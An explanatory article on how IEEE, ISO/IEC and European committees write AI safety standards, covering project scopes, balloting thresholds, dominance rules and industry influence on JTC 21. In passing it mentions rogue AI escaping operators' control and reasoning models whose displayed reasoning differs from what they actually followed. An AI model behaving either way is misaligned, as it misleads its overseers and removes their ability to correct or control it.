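# How consensus standards for AI safety are made, and how they compare with government guidance

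## What a consensus standard is and who writes them for AI

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. For example, a standard might cover how a Wi-Fi connection starts, how large a shipping container is, or how a company manages the security of its data. Committees of engineers and other interested parties write most standards, and most are voluntary. Since 2016, some of these committees have worked on artificial intelligence (AI). Part of that work concerns safety, including how a developer should test a system, manage its risks, or design it to fail without doing harm.

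Government agencies write about the same risks, usually in guidance documents. A guidance document is voluntary advice that an agency drafts, normally opens to public comment, and then issues on its own authority. It can give a developer nearly the same advice as a standard, but the agency decides the final text, whereas objectors on a standards committee have votes and a right to an answer.

A standard, as generally defined, is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A company's own safety policy meets neither condition, even if many competitors copy it. The definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts it in *A Plan for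 Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024).

### Shall, should and may

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), is best known for its Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* classifies documents by how firmly they commit the reader to following them, and each class uses a characteristic verb.

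| IEEE document | What it contains | Usual verb | Meaning of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mandatory requirements | shall | Required, with no deviation |
| Recommended practice | Procedures that IEEE prefers | should | Recommended, but not required |
| Guide | Alternative approaches, with no clear-cut recommendation | may | Permitted |

When a standards committee argues over a single verb, it can be arguing over the whole substance of a clause. If a standard included the rule "The developer shall test the model before release", a developer would have to run the test to conform. With "should", the developer could skip the test and still conform. With "may", the test would be one acceptable option among others.

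Nobody has to adopt an IEEE standard unless a law or a contract requires it, and the standard's mandatory requirements bind only those who claim conformity. Such a claim depends on the normative text, which defines conformity or is needed to implement the standard, while informative text only explains. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* classifies a footnote to a table as normative but a note to the same table as informative. IEEE does not routinely check claims of conformity. Under IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* (2026), a company that puts a standard's number on its product without authorization is making its own declaration and must indicate that IEEE has not certified the product.

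The process used to write a document does not determine how much the document requires. An IEEE guide goes through the same committee and ballot as an IEEE standard, but it may require no more of a developer than an agency's guidance document does.

### What counts as consensus

Guide 2 also defines consensus, and the IEC reproduces the definition in its online dictionary, Electropedia, under *consensus* (2013). Consensus is general agreement in which no important group among the interested parties keeps opposing a substantial issue, reached through a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It "need not imply unanimity", according to a note to the definition.

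That wording requires somebody to judge which interests are important, which issues are substantial, and how long opposition must last to count as sustained. IEEE settles most of this with procedures and vote counts. In a leaflet for policymakers, it describes broad consensus as considering and addressing all viewpoints and then deciding by a majority or supermajority. Under these rules, an objector can be outvoted once the committee has answered the objection.

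International trade law gives the process its wider importance. The World Trade Organization (WTO) obliges member states to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, but its agreement does not name the bodies whose standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of the subject agreed on six principles for developing such standards:

- Transparency: information about current work and proposals is easy to obtain, and outsiders have time to comment in writing.
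- Openness: participation is open to all WTO members without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards answer real regulatory and market needs.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development: poorer countries get a real chance to take part.

McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in over twenty years. Under the transparency principle, as reprinted by the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC 265, "all essential information" about work under way should reach at least the interested parties in every member country.

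The United States has a similar list. A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards written only for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises how agencies apply the law. Its Circular A-119, revised in 2016, names openness, balance and due process among the features of a consensus process. Balance means that no single interest dominates the decision. Due process includes keeping a record good enough to resolve objections and appeals. OMB's draft of the revision also required opportunities to take part "at all stages" and "full access" to other participants' views and objections, but OMB dropped both phrases after commenters called them burdensome or impractical. A body can therefore meet the US criteria without opening every stage of its work to everyone, which may matter when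 some of that work is sensitive.

### The bodies that write for AI

Under IEEE SA's individual method, people take part in projects based on their own qualifications and experience. Under its entity method, the participants are companies, universities, agencies and other organisations, whose representatives may act on instruction. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require everyone in either kind of project to disclose their employers and sponsors. IEEE also declares that it follows the WTO principles, according to a letter about AI research that IEEE-USA (2024), its American policy arm, sent to the US aid agency.

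ISO and IEC work through national delegations. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. Experts join SC 42 through their countries' standards bodies, which vote on its drafts. An engineer at an AI company who wants to change an SC 42 text has to persuade colleagues in their own national body as well as the other delegations.

In 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are also national bodies, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Its main task is to write standards that support the European Union's AI Act. Some of these are meant to become harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming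 that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company can still prove compliance in another way, but in practice the presumption is a strong reason to follow the standard. This gives JTC 21 more influence over regulated companies than a committee has when it writes an ordinary voluntary standard.

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Despite its name, CAISI is not a consensus body. NIST and CAISI carry out research, send staff to standards committees, and write guidance such as NIST AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful models. NIST describes the federal government as one of many participants in a standards system that the private sector leads.

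NIST calls the process behind its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 "consensus-driven", which can mislead, because outsiders were widely consulted but had no vote on the framework. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards shows how the agency usually produces its publications. It collected more than 65 comments on AI standards, held listening sessions, issued a draft in April 2024, received 57 comments on the draft, and revised it. Commenters could influence the text but not block it, and NIST's own editorial review board approved the final version in July.

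### An IEEE project from start to finish

To start a new IEEE standard, a standing committee agrees to sponsor it and files a project authorization request (PAR), which sets the project's title and scope. Once the IEEE SA Standards Board approves the request, the project has four years, which the board can extend. A working group of volunteers then drafts the text in meetings open to all interested parties. When the draft is ready, IEEE invites people to join a separate group of voters, called the balloting group. No interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of this group. The voters have at least 30 days to approve, disapprove or abstain, and to send comments. A 60-day public review opens at the same time, and anyone may comment in it, including people who have no vote. Under the *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a comment resolution group, made up of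 all or part of the working group, must consider every comment and explain why it rejects or alters any of them. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the voters in another ballot, called a recirculation, in which they may change their votes. More rounds follow if negative votes bring new objections within the permitted scope. When the rounds are over and at least three quarters of the votes, not counting abstentions, are in favour, a review committee examines the file, the Standards Board votes on it, and IEEE publishes the standard if the board approves it.

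The last review mainly checks procedure. Under IEEE SA's bylaws, approval indicates that the project followed the rules, that the ballot shows consensus, and that the remaining objections were considered. IEEE SA adds that approval signifies a belief that the document is consistent with good engineering practice. No stage requires a test of whether following the standard reduces the risk it addresses, so the process includes such evidence only if participants bring it.

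### The case for AI standards, and what has happened since

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made an early and full case for applying the consensus standards process to AI. Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, worried that countries competing for AI industry would relax their oversight. He argued that standards bodies already existed and had practice in bringing experts to agreement, and that their standards spread through trade rules, national regulation, government purchasing, and the demands that multinational companies make of their suppliers. He added that rival laboratories could learn something about one another's practices from public commitments to a standard, without full disclosure.

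Cihon distinguishes two kinds of standards by the incentive to follow them. Network standards need little enforcement because each adopter gains when others adopt too. For example, a telephone that can call every other telephone is worth more than one that can call only its own model. Enforced standards, such as pollution limits, place a burden on a company for the benefit of outsiders, so the company has a reason to ignore them unless someone checks. Safety rules for basic AI research belong to this second group, and Cihon expected none to appear without a concerted effort from the AI community.

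Cihon's evidence was by analogy. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying one facility could cost over $100,000. This is good evidence that companies will pay to follow a voluntary standard when regulators and customers reward them for it. It is weaker evidence that such standards achieve their aims, and Cihon conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems. He also noted that the WTO rules cover only products and the processes tied to them, so they could not spread a standard for fundamental research.

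In 2019, SC 42 was working on basic terminology and a few technical reports. It has since published standards for terminology (ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022) and AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), as well as guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894, in 2023). The AI Act has given European standards the kind of legal role that Cihon thought would drive adoption.

IEEE's record is more mixed. Cihon listed fourteen IEEE projects on the ethics and safety of autonomous systems. By April 2024, IEEE-USA's list showed six of them as finished and six with the "P" that marks an open project. Of the ten projects Cihon had classed as network standards, five were finished. Of the four he had classed as enforced, only one was finished, a standard on how employers handle workers' data. The numbers are too small to prove much, but the difference is in the direction he predicted. The unfinished projects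 included P7009, on fail-safe design, which he had singled out as important for long-term safety and whose authorization request dated from July 2017. By April 2024, IEEE had also started a project to define and measure the capabilities of foundation models, the newer, large general-purpose models on which other products run.

### Why AI safety strains the system

Open meetings work well when sharing information does no harm, but some information about AI safety could be dangerous. For example, a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to specify what dangerous help would look like, and IEEE SA's rules let anyone buy the draft that goes to ballot. Cihon warned early on that even plain reporting of what AI systems can do might one day carry significant risks, and he suggested that standards themselves could define how much openness is appropriate.

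Knowledge is also unevenly spread, because the few companies that build the most capable models hold much of the evidence about how those models fail and which safeguards work. Wi-Fi manufacturers needed their products to connect with one another's, so their experts had good reason to join the standards committees. Leading AI companies have less reason to work on a safety standard, since it may add to their costs and expose their methods. In 2019 Cihon found the leading laboratories "conspicuously absent" from the committees. OpenAI's charter described sharing standards research as something for later, and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, was working on best practices instead of formal standards. A committee without these companies lacks the best evidence. But if they attend in large numbers, the people who know most are also the people the standard would constrain,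 so the rules on balanced representation matter more.

Standards also depend on the state of the science. NIST warned in its 2024 plan that a standard that gets ahead of the underlying research may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It judged that terminology, risk management processes and some ways of recording where digital content comes from were at least partly ready to standardise. It wanted further work on some protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on some measurements of how well a safeguard holds up. It thought methods for explaining a model's decisions needed more basic research. NIST made these judgments in July 2024 and expected to revisit them as knowledge grew. They help explain why existing standards focus on process. Without agreed measurements, a committee cannot require a level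 of performance, so it sets out procedures instead: who in a company assesses a risk, what they record, and who signs off.

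## Setting the scope: which risks a project takes on and which it leaves out

The people who propose an IEEE standard choose its subject early. IEEE SA lets them meet for six months, or a year with an extension, before they must submit a project authorization request (PAR). The PAR's scope statement may be only a few sentences long, but it determines whether an AI safety project will deal with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed user, a criminal who uses the chatbot to write malware, or both.

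### What a request contains and who reviews it

The sample form, IEEE SA's *PAR for a New IEEE Standard* (2022), covers more than the scope. Applicants choose the type of document and whether individuals or organisations will vote on it. They name the stakeholders, estimate how many people will take part, and set a target date for the first ballot. They also describe in a few sentences the problem the standard will solve.

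Applicants for an IEEE standards project write the scope as it will appear in the published standard. The scope must state what the standard covers and, if necessary, what it does not. Applicants must also identify similar standards or projects, inside or outside IEEE, and explain why the field needs another. They do not have to justify an exclusion or name a project that will address the excluded risk.

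The New Standards Committee (NesCom), which advises the IEEE SA Standards Board, reviews the request. Its members usually have three to four weeks before a meeting to read the requests, post comments and record a preliminary vote, according to IEEE SA's *Introduction to New Standards Committee (NesCom) and the Process* (2024). If they all favour a request and no comments remain open, they may group it with others in a single motion.

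NesCom checks that a project fits IEEE's purposes, is assigned to the right IEEE society and involves the interested parties. According to IEEE SA's *Tips for NesCom Reviewers* (2024), members need not be experts in every subject, and it is not their role to require changes. They look for clear sentences, spelled-out abbreviations, and numbers where a scope uses words such as "high" or "low". A scope that left out the most dangerous uses of a technology could easily pass this review. Deciding which risks matter is therefore mainly up to the applicants and the standards committee that sponsors them.

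### How the scope limits the draft and the objections

IEEE SA's *Body of an IEEE draft standard*, a chapter of its style manual, requires a draft's scope to stay within the scope of the approved project authorization request (PAR). The balloting group decides whether a draft complies. IEEE SA's *PAR Submitter Overview and Process* (2024) explains that a working group that wants a different scope has to apply for a modified PAR, which the New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews afresh.

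The rule limits what a group can add more than what it can leave out. A group approved to write about harm to chatbot users cannot add a chapter on cyberattacks without going back to NesCom. But a group whose request lists four risks, and whose draft covers only three, is arguably still within its scope. IEEE SA advises groups to request a modified PAR for any change, including a narrower scope. If a group doesn't, the voters have to notice the omission themselves.

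Voters are supposed to read the project authorization request (PAR) along with the draft, according to IEEE SA's *Guidelines for Commenting on Draft Standards* (2025). Scope can also affect whether their objections count. The comment resolution group may rule a comment out of scope if it does not concern the proposed standard. If the group rules out every comment behind a negative vote and gives the voter specific reasons, the vote may count as a negative "without comment", which is excluded from the approval rate.

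Suppose 72 people approve a draft and 28 disapprove with comments. Approval is 72%, below the 75% that IEEE requires. If the working group rules out all the comments from five of the objectors, approval becomes 72 out of 95, or about 76%, and the draft passes. The group has to explain each of the five excluded votes to the committee that reviews the finished file, which is a safeguard against abuse.

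An objector who says the draft omits a risk named in the PAR has a strong claim to an answer. Asking the draft to cover a risk the PAR excludes is a weaker objection, because even a sympathetic working group could not add the material without a modified PAR. The best time to contest an exclusion is before the board approves the PAR, though few outsiders are likely to be watching then.

### Four scopes compared

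Four current IEEE projects on AI risk draw their boundaries in very different places.

| Project | Board approval | What the scope covers | What it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3395 | September 2023 | Malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI | Detail on particular applications |
| P3396 | September 2023 | How to define and evaluate AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility | Names no particular danger |
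| P3511 | December 2024 | How organisations define, evaluate and treat the risks of generative AI | Names no particular danger |
| P3953 | February 2026 | Harm to users of conversational AI, and unreliable behaviour | Malicious use by users |

IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* (P3395) has the most alarming list of risks, which includes AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. An AI race usually means competition that pushes developers or countries to neglect safety. Organisational risks are accidents caused by failings inside a company, and a rogue AI is a system that its operators can no longer control. The scope does not define these terms, but the standard is meant to include definitions and a strategy for reducing risk.

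IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (P3953) covers ways to keep a chatbot within its intended use, protect users' privacy, and direct a user in crisis to help. It expressly excludes users who intend to commit crimes, and gives cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation campaigns as examples.

The other two are about method. P3396 is a recommended practice, which IEEE SA describes as a "principles-based framework" for the whole life of an AI system. P3511, IEEE SA's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is titled a standard for guidelines, which is odd because guidelines normally contain no mandatory requirements. How much of it a company must follow won't be clear until the text is final.

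None of the four projects had reached a ballot by autumn 2026, as far as IEEE's public listings show. IEEE Computer Society's *Active PARs*, a list of projects under its AI standards committee, listed P3395, P3396 and P3511 as being in "draft development". P3953 belongs to a committee on the social implications of technology, and IEEE SA listed it only as an active project.

### What the P3395 authors wanted covered

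In October 2024, eleven months after the P3395 group first met, ten of its volunteers published *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on what the standard should address. They included the group's chair, Marina Cortês, a physicist at the University of Lisbon. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is neither a consensus document nor an IEEE position.

Their main concern was critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications and transport. They feared cascade failures, in which a fault in one system spreads to others that depend on it. Their leading example was the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024, which by their count disabled 8.5 million machines. They conceded that AI as such was not involved. The lessons they drew were to forbid single points of failure, control which software has high-level privileges, and test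 updates before release. These rules are sensible, but they are ordinary software engineering, and the example is little help in deciding which extra safeguards an AI model needs.

The paper expressed much less concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. It saw "no threat to human existence" from AGI and concluded that the working group's scope would not include risks from it "in whatever instantiation". This is hard to reconcile with the PAR, which names rogue AI, and the listed scope still named it two years later. The two positions could be compatible if "rogue AI" means narrower systems that escape their operators' control, but neither the scope nor the paper makes clear whether it does.

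The paper's reasons for leaving AGI out are thin. An earlier passage makes a milder claim, that "some of us, as physicists," believe AGI poses no immediate risk. The paper mentions that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had criticised the arguments against AGI arriving soon, and replies that weak arguments on one side do not prove the other side right. That is true, but it is no reason to exclude the risk. The paper also argues that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from present dangers and makes people feel helpless, and compares it with fears in the 1930s that radio would end democracy. This argument is about priorities and public debate, and does not show that the danger is small.

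*AI Horizon Scanning* (Tambouratzis, Cortês and Liddle, 2024), a companion paper published a month later, discusses models that work through a problem before answering. Among the risks, it lists that the reasoning shown to the user may differ from the reasoning the system actually followed. This complicates the exclusion, because a person who supervises such a model could be misled whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

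The first paper also shows how many other subjects were competing for the group's attention. It covers disinformation, privacy, data poisoning, energy use and fraud in academic publishing. It sets out three views of who should be in charge of AI (governments, technology companies or individual citizens) and finds problems with each. In one panel discussion that the authors report, a moderator asked which law the speakers would pass if nobody resisted. The five speakers, one of them a co-author of the paper, gave five different answers:

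- giving people control over how others use their data
- protecting free speech, with large investments in media literacy
- restricting targeted advertising
- setting up a national registry of data brokers
- learning from European data protection law

None of these corresponds directly to the four risks in the P3395 scope. To address hidden disagreement, the authors proposed that a group writing a global standard should declare its assumptions before presenting its results. That would be useful here, since someone who read only the PAR would expect the standard to cover rogue AI.

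### Narrow scopes and broad ones

The P3953 exclusion shows why a narrow scope is attractive. The working group does not have to agree on how to test whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon, or find people qualified to judge. It can concentrate on users' wellbeing, where psychologists and product designers have relevant experience. The published scope gives no reason for the exclusion, so these benefits may not have motivated it. Industry groups make similar choices. Cortês and colleagues note that the Coalition for Secure AI, which large technology companies launched in 2024, excluded misinformation, bias and the generation of malware from its scope.

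Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, and Oxford's Martin School concluded that including more stakeholders in an international scientific assessment of AI risk makes it slower and its purpose less clear, and that covering many topics could make it less coherent. A standards committee faces much the same trade-off.

The drawback is that users and attackers are not always easy to separate. A parent and a poisoner can both ask a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. P3953 would cover the parent's safety but not the poisoner's crime, even though the developer has to design one response for both. A company might also advertise that its chatbot conforms to a safety standard, and few customers would check whether the standard covered cyberattacks.

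A broad scope avoids some of this, because the same group has to consider both kinds of user. But it can also produce a document so general that anyone would conform to it, or so long that only large companies can afford to conform. Tambouratzis and colleagues warn about the second outcome, because a large company can assign many staff to produce the documents a standard requires, while a small one may struggle.

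P3395 was still in draft after three of the four years that IEEE allows before an extension, but this does not show that broad projects stall. Most projects on the AI committee's list (54 of 73) were also in draft development. Some narrow projects had moved further, including one on child safety in generative models (P3462) and one on testing computer vision models for vulnerabilities (P3157), both of which had reached the final review committee. However, a broad project, a "holistic framework" for foundation models (P3430), was already in ballot, while a narrow one on animated talking portraits (P3374) was still in draft. The list also leaves out projects that have finished or been abandoned, so it cannot be used to work out how often either kind succeeds.

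Slow progress may have other causes. Cortês and colleagues found that parts of their white paper went out of date within two or three weeks, and they complained that volunteer work on AI safety lacks funding. Either problem could delay a project, whether its scope is broad or narrow.

### Do overlapping projects help?

The projects overlap most in their definitions. P3395, P3396 and P3511 are all meant to define risk or related terms, and another group is preparing a general standard on AI terminology (P3123). Two more projects, on the security of generative models (P7018) and the evaluation of language models (P3419), also cover parts of safety.

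Some of this duplication could be useful. Individuals vote on P3395 and P3396, and organisations vote on P3511, so developers may eventually be able to compare the results. If P3395 never reached a ballot, a company could still use the P3511 process to manage misuse of its models. The projects could also fit together, with P3396 supplying the definitions, P3511 the management process and P3395 the safeguards. The experts at the Carnegie Endowment meeting likewise doubted that any single institution could bring the world to agreement on AI's risks.

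All these groups need time from volunteers who understand how advanced models fail, and such people are scarce. The P3395 paper has ten authors and lists no leading AI developer among their affiliations. The project lists do not show how many people serve on several groups at once, so it is hard to tell how much the projects draw volunteers away from one another. Writing duplicate definitions seems the least worthwhile use of volunteers' time. If two standards define "risk" differently, a company that follows both may have to assess the same model twice.

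Having many projects does not ensure that one of them covers the gravest risks. Of these four, only P3395 names malicious use and rogue AI. P3953 excludes malicious use by users, and the P3395 paper proposed leaving out any risk from AGI. P3396 and P3511 could address both dangers through general procedures, but neither project's scope requires this.

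## Who takes part and who gets a vote

Participation matters because someone has to notice and object when a draft standard leaves out a risk. At IEEE, anyone interested can attend meetings of the working group that writes a draft, but stricter rules govern the mix of people in the balloting group that votes on it. ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies give the vote to national delegations instead. Most of the evidence about who attends AI committees comes from Europe, where campaigners accuse large technology companies of dominating the work.

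### Joining an IEEE working group

Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, ordinary members of a working group that uses the individual method pay no membership fee, although the group may charge for meetings to cover its costs. In an entity project, by contrast, an organisation must be an entity member of IEEE SA to vote in the working group. Staff of non-member organisations may observe, and may speak if the chair allows it, but they cannot get copies of the drafts.

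Participants must disclose their employers and sponsors, including indirect funders, even if they have a confidentiality agreement with a client. If an employer's ownership might matter, they must also name the organisation that ultimately controls it. Participants who hide an affiliation can lose their right to vote, and their organisation can also lose its rights if a disclosure is false.

These rules let a working group see who its members work for, but they do not fix what share comes from each kind of employer. IEEE's leaflet for policymakers describes balance as taking steps to give many kinds of stakeholder an opportunity to participate. A working group made up mostly of AI developers' employees can still write an AI standard, provided it gives other views a fair hearing. This gives developers an advantage, because the working group chooses the structure and wording that everyone else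 reacts to.

### The one-third limit

People who vote on the finished draft must be IEEE SA members or pay a fee for that ballot. The usual interest categories are producer, user and general interest, and the working group can add others, such as academics or testing laboratories. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a balloting group of individuals should have at least 10 members, and a group of organisations must have at least five.

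In a group of five organisations, the limit of one third per category means that each must come from a different category, because two from the same category would be 40% of the voters. A group of ten individuals needs members from at least four categories, because no category can have more than three people.

The limit prevents any one category from approving a standard alone. But a category that fills its whole third has a veto if its members vote together, since they can keep approval below the required 75%. AI developers could use this veto to block a draft with a costly testing requirement, and academics could use it to block a draft with no testing requirement. The veto only stops the draft, so objectors who want a better one still have to persuade the working group.

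The standards committee that sponsors the project checks the balance of voters before the ballot. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because IEEE SA releases the list of voters, with their affiliations and categories, only after it approves the standard.

### When one company has many voters

Individuals choose their own category based on their technical background, so colleagues can be in different categories. An engineer who worked in hospitals for years before joining an AI developer could reasonably register as a user of medical AI.

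Suppose a balloting group has ten producers, ten users and ten people in the general interest category. One AI company employs three of the producers and three of the users, and it pays two consultants in the general interest category to take part. No category makes up more than a third of the group. But if those eight people vote against a draft and the other 22 approve it, approval is 73% and the draft fails.

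IEEE has a separate rule against dominance for cases like this. The bylaws define dominance as using superior leverage, strength or representation in a way that shuts out fair consideration of other views or hinders the work. The default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominating party as one. In the example, approval would rise to 22 out of 23, or 96%, and the draft would pass.

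Standards committees must watch for dominance and report any reasonable suspicion of it, but only the IEEE SA Standards Board can decide that it exists and approve a remedy. IEEE SA's *Dominance FAQs* list warning signs, such as people who always vote together or who come in late to vote without hearing the debate. Chairs can respond by asking members to explain their votes and by recording those votes in the minutes.

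Independent experts may vote together because they agree, and IEEE SA does not treat the signs as proof. The bylaws also condemn an "unduly high proportion" of voters from one organisation but give no number, so the board would have to judge whether eight out of 30 is too many. The board can merge only the votes it can trace, and a consultant who earns most of their income from AI companies but attends at their own expense arguably has no sponsor to disclose.

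### Voting by company or by country

IEEE's entity method deals with funding more directly. Each organisation has one vote however many staff it sends, and a subsidiary cannot join separately from the company that controls it. Each representative must declare that their organisation is not knowingly funding another voter to influence the result. The drawback is that an independent expert has no vote. A working group can invite such an expert to advise it for up to three meetings per project.

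National standards bodies decide who takes part in JTC 21, the European committee on AI. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport tells researchers who want to help with a draft on data and bias to ask their national body to nominate them. The nominated experts speak for themselves or their employers in the working groups, but national delegations vote on drafts and decide strategy. Each delegation presents a position agreed in a national "mirror committee", and the rules require the head of delegation to keep to it.

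Under this system, a company can't win a vote by sending many people to the European meeting. However, a multinational with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees and argue for the same position in each, while a small German company may have access only to the German one. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert who had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions. This looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager".

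IEEE's disclosure rule would make that pattern easier to spot. Participants at JTC 21 meetings hear only a speaker's name and country, according to the report.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom other users' posts or event pages described as involved. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. It also examined the membership of three national mirror committees.

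| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not stated | Not stated |

More than half of the corporate representatives on JTC 21 came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most of the European companies had one representative each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

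The sample is incomplete. The European Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives more than 300. There is also reason to expect bias in what people reported about themselves, though the campaigners saw none, because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial motive to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. The national figures offer some reassurance, since they come from information that the standards bodies publish and also show industry in the majority.

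More recently, however, the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire about members' backgrounds that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. The Commission reported it in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to the campaigners that industry was still the majority. The Commission did not say in its reply how many people answered the questionnaire, and the full results are on a platform that requires a personal login.

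The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Corporations make up 38% of the campaigners' sample and form a majority only when consultancies are included. If the questionnaire classed consultants as independents, both counts could describe much the same committee. The Commission does not explain how it classed them, and the campaigners could not identify the consultants' clients.

Membership is also a poor measure of influence, because many members do little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If most of those five work for large companies, a balanced membership list does little to limit those companies' influence.

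### The case that large companies dominate

Volunteers on JTC 21 usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One member of a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described attending the meetings and gathering her members' feedback as a full-time job. A large company can hire someone to do this. It may also have an internal AI policy ready to submit when a working group asks for text, and it has less to change if the standard stays close to that policy.

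Smaller companies have similar complaints. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists unequal participation and influence in standards committees among the problems facing AI providers. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, so this criticism comes from within the industry as well as from its opponents.

Large companies also hold useful positions. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. This doesn't prove that either company changed a clause, but a head of delegation can influence how the committee reaches the national position, even if they cannot alter it.

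The European Commission replies that the work needs people with technical and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for including developers, because an engineer who builds AI systems is likely to know whether a proposed test is feasible and what it would cost.

That argument is weaker as a reason to give developers a majority or keep affiliations private. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every AI provider. That is a fair objection to the conflict rule, but IEEE requires people to disclose their affiliations without excluding them. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing the membership would affect CEN and CENELEC's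 business model.

The best-documented test of corporate influence is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An expert who served on both JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42, told the campaigners that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for this work. Other experts objected that the standard covered how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. They also objected to its definition of risk, which the first expert said would let a company weigh people's rights against its profits.

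The push failed, and after an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for this part of the Act.

So well-resourced companies can lose, even when one of their employees is the editor. But they lost in JTC 21, whose standards the Commission must approve before they have legal effect. SC 42 has no such reviewer, and according to the same expert, nobody there had challenged the definition of risk until the issue came up in JTC 21.

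### What funding and formal seats have changed

A 2012 EU regulation guarantees small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a place in European standards work. Four organisations represent them and receive EU grants. The amounts below are annual averages for all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Interest | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
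| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Some of these roles carry influence. Small Business Standards leads the group that is drafting several of the most important standards for the AI Act, and a working group's leader judges when the group has reached consensus. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the drafting.

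None of the four has a vote, so if ETUC opposes a clause in the final text, it has to find national delegations willing to vote against it. The four also have no automatic right to attend SC 42. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under development closely resembled international ones, so others may have settled much of such a text at the international level before a consumer group sees it in Europe.

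People without a seat can comment when a draft is nearly finished. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a member country can send comments during the public enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. Commenting takes far less time and money than attending meetings for years, but by then most of the draft's structure is in place.

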